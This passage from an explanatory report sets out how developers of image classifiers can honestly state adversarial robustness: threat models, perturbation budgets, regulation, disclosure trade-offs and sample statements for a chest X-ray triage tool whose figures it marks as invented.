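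Manufacturers can also get advance approval for certain changes to a device. They submit a plan that describes each change and how they will assess it, and once the plan is approved, they can make those changes without a new submission. Final FDA guidance from August 2025 recommends what to include in these plans for AI devices. Because retraining can weaken a model's resistance to attack, a manufacturer could promise in its plan to repeat the robustness tests after each update.

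### No agreed test or pass mark

None of these laws, orders or guidance documents seems to set a minimum robust accuracy, a perturbation budget or a standard attack, so a developer can choose a test its model does well on. For example, the CIFAR-10 model that ranked first on the usual test did much worse when the photographs or the attacks changed, so an operator who saw only its best result would expect too much of it.

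Article 13 should discourage developers from reporting only the best figure, because it covers the performance an operator can expect and the circumstances that could reduce it. A developer who knows that a stronger attack or a new camera makes a model much less robust would struggle to justify leaving that out of the instructions. But the article explicitly requires metrics only for accuracy, so some developers may argue that a general description of their security tests is enough.

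Regulators have good reasons not to set a single pass mark for every classifier. A robust accuracy of 75% might be useful for an extra malware detector but dangerous for a door that opens automatically. A fixed test would also go out of date as attacks improve, and developers could train their models to pass it. Regulators could instead require every developer to report the budget, the attacks and the number of attempts, while setting different minimums for different uses.

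The EU is relying on technical standards to fill in much of this detail. In 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organizations, to write standards for the AI Act, including for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They missed the original deadline of April 2025. In October 2025, they adopted special measures to speed up the work, aiming to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026.

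These standards will be voluntary, but once the Commission lists one in the EU's Official Journal, developers who follow it will be legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. As of early October 2026, the Commission doesn't seem to have listed a standard for resistance to adversarial examples.

The delay matters most for remote face recognition. Its developers may assess their own systems if they can follow listed standards in full. Without such standards, an outside body generally has to do the assessment and judge what level of resistance is "appropriate" without an agreed test. The Commission can write its own specifications if the standards are late or inadequate.

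Even the finished standards may not specify a minimum robust accuracy. They have to cover tumour scans, face recognition and software that ranks job applicants, so they will probably explain how to choose and document a test rather than set one threshold for every use. ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on the robustness of neural networks, already takes this approach, describing ways to assess a network without setting a pass mark.

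## How should developers describe the limits of a robust model?

Developers have no agreed test or pass mark to refer to, so they have to decide for themselves how to describe a robust model. No amount of testing can establish that a classifier is "secure against adversarial attacks", because testers can report only that the attacks they tried have failed. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call robustness a "negative goal" because a defence is truly effective only if no attack can get past it.

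The claim is also hard to disprove. If someone fools the classifier with a sticker, the developer can reply that the claim covered only small pixel changes. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence needs a stated threat model, because without one either no experiment could contradict the claim or almost any would.

Developers should make claims about robustness that an outsider could test and find false. But a narrow claim can be true and still leave users exposed. If a developer claims only that a model resists tiny pixel changes, a successful attack with larger changes doesn't refute that claim. A hospital would still want to know about the attack, so the developer also has to describe what it didn't test.

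### What the statement should include

The threat model should cover what the attacker wants, knows and can change. For example, the attacker might want to hide a disease, have a copy of the model, and be able to edit X-ray files. Developers should report results for hiding a disease separately from results for faking one, because different attackers want different errors.

Few users will understand a perturbation budget of 4/255. Developers can describe it as "up to 1.6% of the range from black to white", which works for any file. "Four brightness steps" isn't much clearer than the fraction, because the size of a step depends on the file. If an X-ray file stores 4,096 brightness levels, the same budget allows a change of 64 levels. A pair of sample images would also help.

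A result at one budget doesn't show how quickly protection fades as changes get larger. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the attack success rate against the budget, up to the point where attacks always succeed. The plot also helps check the test, because the attack is probably faulty if a classifier still seems to resist changes large enough to erase the picture.

Developers should name the attacks they used to test the model, give the date of the test, and say whether anyone designed an attack specifically for the model. Random changes to the inputs cannot replace these attacks, because an attacker can search for rare errors that random tests would almost never find.

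Testers who use several attacks should count a scan as correct only if every attack on it fails. Suppose two attacks each fool a model on 20% of scans, with no scans in common. A developer who reports only one of the attacks would give a robust accuracy of 80%, although an attacker who can try both succeeds on 40% of scans.

Users also need to know how accurate the robust model and a standard model are on the same unaltered inputs. Published results usually lack this comparison. The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices recommends confidence intervals for all performance estimates, and separate results by characteristics such as age, sex, disease severity and scanning equipment. A developer could also report how much robust training reduces accuracy for each of these groups.

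Developers should explain what a confidence interval from an attack test covers. If a model finds disease in 640 of 1,000 attacked scans, the 95% interval for its robust sensitivity is about 61% to 67%. That range accounts for chance in which scans the testers picked, but not for a better attack, which could push the sensitivity far below 61%.

In the statement, developers should also estimate the risk that remains with all safeguards in place and tell users what to do if they suspect an attack.

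### Listing untested attacks

Developers can't list every attack they haven't tried, but a taxonomy can stop them from overlooking whole categories. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), also known as AI 100-2, provides one. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. It also gives each kind of attack an identifier, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion with altered inputs and NISTAML.013 for data poisoning.

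A developer could mark each identifier that applies to classifiers as tested or untested. This would show, for example, that a model trained to resist altered scans might have no protection against poisoned training data. But the categories are broad. A developer that had tested only tiny pixel changes could mark "evasion" as tested, so the list is useful only alongside the threat model and budget.

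The list should also include simple tricks, because real attackers use them. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing websites, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used methods such as cropping, masking and blurring instead of computing the best change to each pixel. The study covered only uncertain cases, so it doesn't show how attackers beat the detector when it was confident.

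Face recognition attracts simple attacks too. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the checks it ran for US state agencies. People wore masks or used deepfakes or pictures of someone else to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. Those agencies would learn very little about such attempts from a model's robust accuracy on small pixel changes.

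Vassilev and colleagues do not recommend a level of acceptable risk, because that depends heavily on the use. A developer can likewise report the risk and leave the operator to decide whether to accept it.

### Using a model card

A model card is a natural place for this information. The FDA's draft includes an example layout with entries for the device's version and date, intended use, accuracy, "known biases or failure modes", and risks, including cybersecurity risks. Developers could report robust accuracy beside ordinary accuracy and list the untested attacks under limitations.

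The draft also includes a sample public summary for an imaginary heart-screening device. The summary gives detailed accuracy figures, but its entry on cybersecurity testing contains only a statement that the manufacturer did the testing and supplied the documents. A manufacturer could follow this example and still tell users almost nothing about attacks. The draft's two minimum cybersecurity tests are sending the software malformed data and trying to break into it. Neither would normally measure how often small changes to a valid scan cause a wrong diagnosis.

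The sample summary is more helpful on ordinary errors. It states that among 1,000 patients, the device would correctly identify 168 of the 200 who have the disease and wrongly flag 136 of the 800 who don't. Developers could describe attacks with the same kind of count.

### Rewriting the claim for three readers

Suppose the claim "our classifier is secure against adversarial attacks" describes software that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and moves urgent cases to the front of the queue. A radiologist still reads every X-ray. The product, tests and figures in the three versions below are invented.

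#### For the hospital's security team (invented figures)

> Version 3.2 resists some attempts to fool it by altering an X-ray file, but not all. In June 2026, an outside laboratory tested it against an attacker who has a copy of the model and can change each pixel's brightness by up to 1.6% of its range. The laboratory used AutoAttack (a standard set of four attacks) and another attack designed for this model. It counted an X-ray as correctly classified only if every attack failed.

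| Test | Standard model | Version 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Large collapsed lungs found, unaltered X-rays (700) | 98% | 98% |
| Small collapsed lungs found, unaltered X-rays (300) | 78% | 68% |
| X-rays correctly cleared, unaltered (4,000) | 93% | 91% |
| Collapsed lungs found when an attacker tries to hide them (1,000) | 2% | 64% |
| X-rays correctly cleared when an attacker tries to fake a collapsed lung (4,000) | 1% | 70% |

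> Small collapsed lungs are the easiest to hide, and version 3.2 finds only 30% of them under attack. If the attacker can make changes twice as large, the software finds 31% of all collapsed lungs instead of 64%. We have not tested edits that erase the visible signs of a collapsed lung, X-rays redrawn by an image generator, or tampering with our training data. In a trial, radiologists using the software missed about a third of the collapsed lungs that an attack had hidden from the software. We therefore estimate that about 12 of every 100 such attacks would get past both the software and the radiologist. If you suspect an attack, stop using the software's results for the affected X-rays and ask a radiologist to read the originals from the scanner. Keep both sets of files and the access records, and call our security line.

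#### For clinicians (invented figures)

> This software finds about 98 of every 100 large collapsed lungs, but only 68 of every 100 small ones. A version without protection against tampering would find 78 of the small ones. Someone who alters an X-ray file can still make the software miss a collapsed lung that a radiologist can see. A negative result does not rule out a collapsed lung. If the result does not match the image, radiologists should rely on their own reading, check the original from the scanner and tell the security team.

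#### For patients

> A computer program helps us decide which X-rays to read first. A doctor reads every X-ray, including yours. The program can make mistakes. It has some protection against tampering but is not completely secure. If you have new chest pain or your breathing gets worse, get medical help straight away, even if your result was clear. You can ask us how well the program works.

### What each version may omit

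A developer can reasonably omit a detail if it wouldn't change what the reader should do and omitting it doesn't make the product seem better than it is.

The clinician's version omits the budget, the names of the attacks and the 64% figure. A radiologist can't tell by eye whether someone has changed the pixels by 1.6% or 3%, and should do the same thing in either case. But the developer still needs to include the drop in sensitivity for small collapsed lungs, because it affects everyday work. The overall figure alone would mislead, since overall sensitivity falls by just 3 percentage points, from 92% to 89%, while sensitivity for small collapsed lungs falls by 10 points.

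The patient's version has no figures because learning that the software resists 64% of attacks instead of 70% wouldn't help a patient decide when to seek care. The hospital could also choose not to mention tampering, since it would then be making no claim about security. But if it keeps "some protection against tampering", it must also keep "not completely secure".

This short version is acceptable only because a doctor reads every X-ray. If the software cleared some X-rays by itself, those patients would need to know that no doctor had looked at their X-rays, and to know how often the software misses a collapsed lung.

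The security team needs the most detail because it decides who may upload files and whether to add other checks. Leaving out the date or the untested attacks would mislead the team, since both affect how far it can rely on the 64%.

### Will readers understand it?

Even specialists can misread a careful test. Carlini and colleagues describe an earlier paper, co-written by one of them, in which researchers tested defences against attackers who didn't know a defence was in use. The researchers wanted to show that some defences failed even against such weak attackers. They later regretted not making this explicit, and asked others to stop citing the paper as support for testing defences that way.

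Users without that background need simpler material. The FDA, which based its example model card on user research, reports that people find a digital card easier to digest if they can expand each section as needed. A developer could show the clinician's version first and let readers open the security team's version underneath.

People may not act on a limit even if they understand it. In the earlier trial, wrong advice from a language model misled physicians even though they had taken a 20-hour course on AI. A paragraph of warnings may well have less effect than a course. A warning could also lead doctors to ignore correct results, which would do more harm than good if attacks are rare.

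None of this evidence comes from a direct test of a robustness statement, so it can't show whether the clinician's version would make doctors check the software more carefully. The FDA's draft recommends showing that users can understand and apply important information when making clinical decisions. A developer could give one group of radiologists the original "secure" claim and another the rewritten version, then ask both to read the same X-rays, some of them altered. The developer should measure how often each group accepts wrong results and rejects correct ones.

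Such a test needn't be huge. If radiologists who read the "secure" claim accept 60% of the wrong results, the developer would need about 170 independent readings of altered X-rays in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 45%.

### Does disclosure help attackers?

The main objection to publishing a model's limits is that attackers will read them too. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) tested one part of this objection in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, presented at AAMAS 2026, a conference on autonomous agents. They asked how much an attacker gains from knowing whether a model has a defence against adversarial examples.

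Researchers tried nine transfer attacks on 181 models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. These attacks generally work better if the substitute model and the target are both defended or both undefended. The table shows the share of ImageNet pictures that the target misclassified under one of the nine attacks.

| Attacker's substitute model | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
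| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

An attacker who knows that the target is defended will choose a defended substitute and cause errors on 36.41% of pictures. The operator could secretly use an undefended model about 22% of the time, so that the attacker can't be sure which model is in use. If both sides then choose their best strategies, the error rate is 36.07%. Disclosure therefore lets the attacker cause 34 more errors per 10,000 attacked pictures.

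Fenaux and colleagues repeated the calculation for every attack on both datasets. An attacker who knew about the defence gained between 0.02 and 1.04 points in 11 of the 18 cases and nothing in the other seven. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, the gain was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10.

Fenaux and colleagues conclude that hiding a defence can improve security. But the gain is tiny, and it depends on the attacker believing that the model might be undefended. A company loses this gain if it advertises its classifier as robust, because attackers then know that the model is defended.

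In the study's CIFAR-10 tests, the best attack with an undefended substitute raised the error rate of defended models by 4.61 points, while the best attack with a defended substitute raised it by 17.19 points, or 3.73 times as much. This gap shows the advantage of choosing the right substitute rather than the harm from disclosure, since an attacker can often choose correctly without any disclosure. Secrecy would help against an attacker who guessed wrong, but one who can submit two pictures can try both substitutes.

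#### What is worth keeping secret

Keeping the model's parameters secret seems to matter far more. On average, the robust CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's list misclassify 46.6% of pictures when the attacker has their parameters. The best transfer attack in Fenaux and colleagues' tests, which doesn't require the parameters, caused errors on 29.5%. For ImageNet, the figures are 53.3% and 36.5%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used somewhat different sets of models, but the difference is about 17 points on both datasets.

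Developers still shouldn't rely on keeping the parameters secret or report only the more favorable transfer result. An employee could leak the parameters, and an attacker may not need them. Vassilev and colleagues note that recent attacks can fool a classifier using only its answers, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries.

Carlini and colleagues suggest that a secret a defence depends on must be easy to replace if it leaks, and that attackers must be unable to work it out by querying the system. A key for signing scans can meet both conditions. The design of a defence doesn't meet the first, because a developer would have to build and train a new model to replace it.

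These considerations favour giving different people different amounts of detail.

| Information | Who should have it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model, budget, overall accuracy with and without attack, untested kinds of attack | Everyone | Buyers need it to compare products |
| Kinds of input that are easiest to attack, full test reports | Operators and serious buyers, in confidence | Operators can add checks, but attackers could choose easier targets |
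| Model parameters and code | Outside testers under contract | They can look for stronger attacks |
| Signing keys | Only those who run the signing system | Anyone with a key could sign altered scans |

The security team's version above would therefore be confidential, because it reveals that small collapsed lungs are the easiest to hide. The developer could publish the rest. Confidential details may still leak if hundreds of hospitals have them, and a dishonest clinic could be one of the customers, so the developer should assume that some attackers will eventually read these details.

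Restricting access to the model also means that fewer people can check it. Carlini and colleagues urge researchers to release their code and trained models so that outsiders can find mistakes in the original tests. A company that keeps its model private loses most of that help, and the few testers it hires may miss an attack that someone else would have found.

Fenaux and colleagues studied a single defender, so their results don't cover another danger of disclosure. If every company publishes its robust accuracy, criminals could target customers of the weakest product. But buyers could use the same figures to avoid that product, which would give its developer a strong incentive to improve it. Publishing a high figure may also deter some attackers, at least where a failed attack is likely to get them caught.

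### When a new attack appears

A robustness figure can become wrong even if the model never changes. Carlini and colleagues dated their checklist for testing defences and told readers where to find the latest revision, because they expected the most common mistakes to change. A robustness statement should likewise give its date, the exact version of the model, and where readers can find updates.

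If the new attack falls within the stated threat model, the published robust accuracy was too high, and the developer should correct it. If the attack falls outside the threat model because it uses larger changes or a different method of tampering, the published figure remains valid, but the developer should move the attack from the untested list to a list of known weaknesses.

A defence may still be useful after a correction. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), the earlier study of thirteen broken defences, mainly examined whether the original tests had been good enough. It leaves open the possibility that some of the techniques improve robustness. An update should give both the old and new figures so operators can judge whether the remaining protection is worth having.

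For the X-ray software, the update to the security team might read as follows, again with invented figures:

> When attackers use a new method to hide collapsed lungs, version 3.2 finds 41% of them, down from 64%. The software has not changed; our June test overestimated its protection. We now estimate that about 20 of every 100 attempts to hide a collapsed lung would get past both the software and the radiologist, up from 12. Until further notice, we recommend accepting X-rays only directly from your own scanners.

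The estimate of 20 assumes that radiologists still miss a third of the cases hidden from the software, so the developer should repeat that trial with the new attack. The clinician's and patient's versions can stay as they are, because neither contains a figure for attacks or a promise of complete protection.

Operators should hear about a serious new attack before the public does, so that they can restrict uploads or switch the software off. The FDA's draft suggests that device monitoring plans include a procedure for telling users about the results and any countermeasures. Software companies often delay publishing a weakness until they have fixed it, but the weakness behind a new attack may have no known fix. The developer should therefore set a date by which it will tell the public, even if no fix is ready.

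If the developer retrains the model to resist the new attack, it needs to repeat the old tests and issue a new statement. It should also keep the statement for version 3.2 available to hospitals that haven't yet updated.
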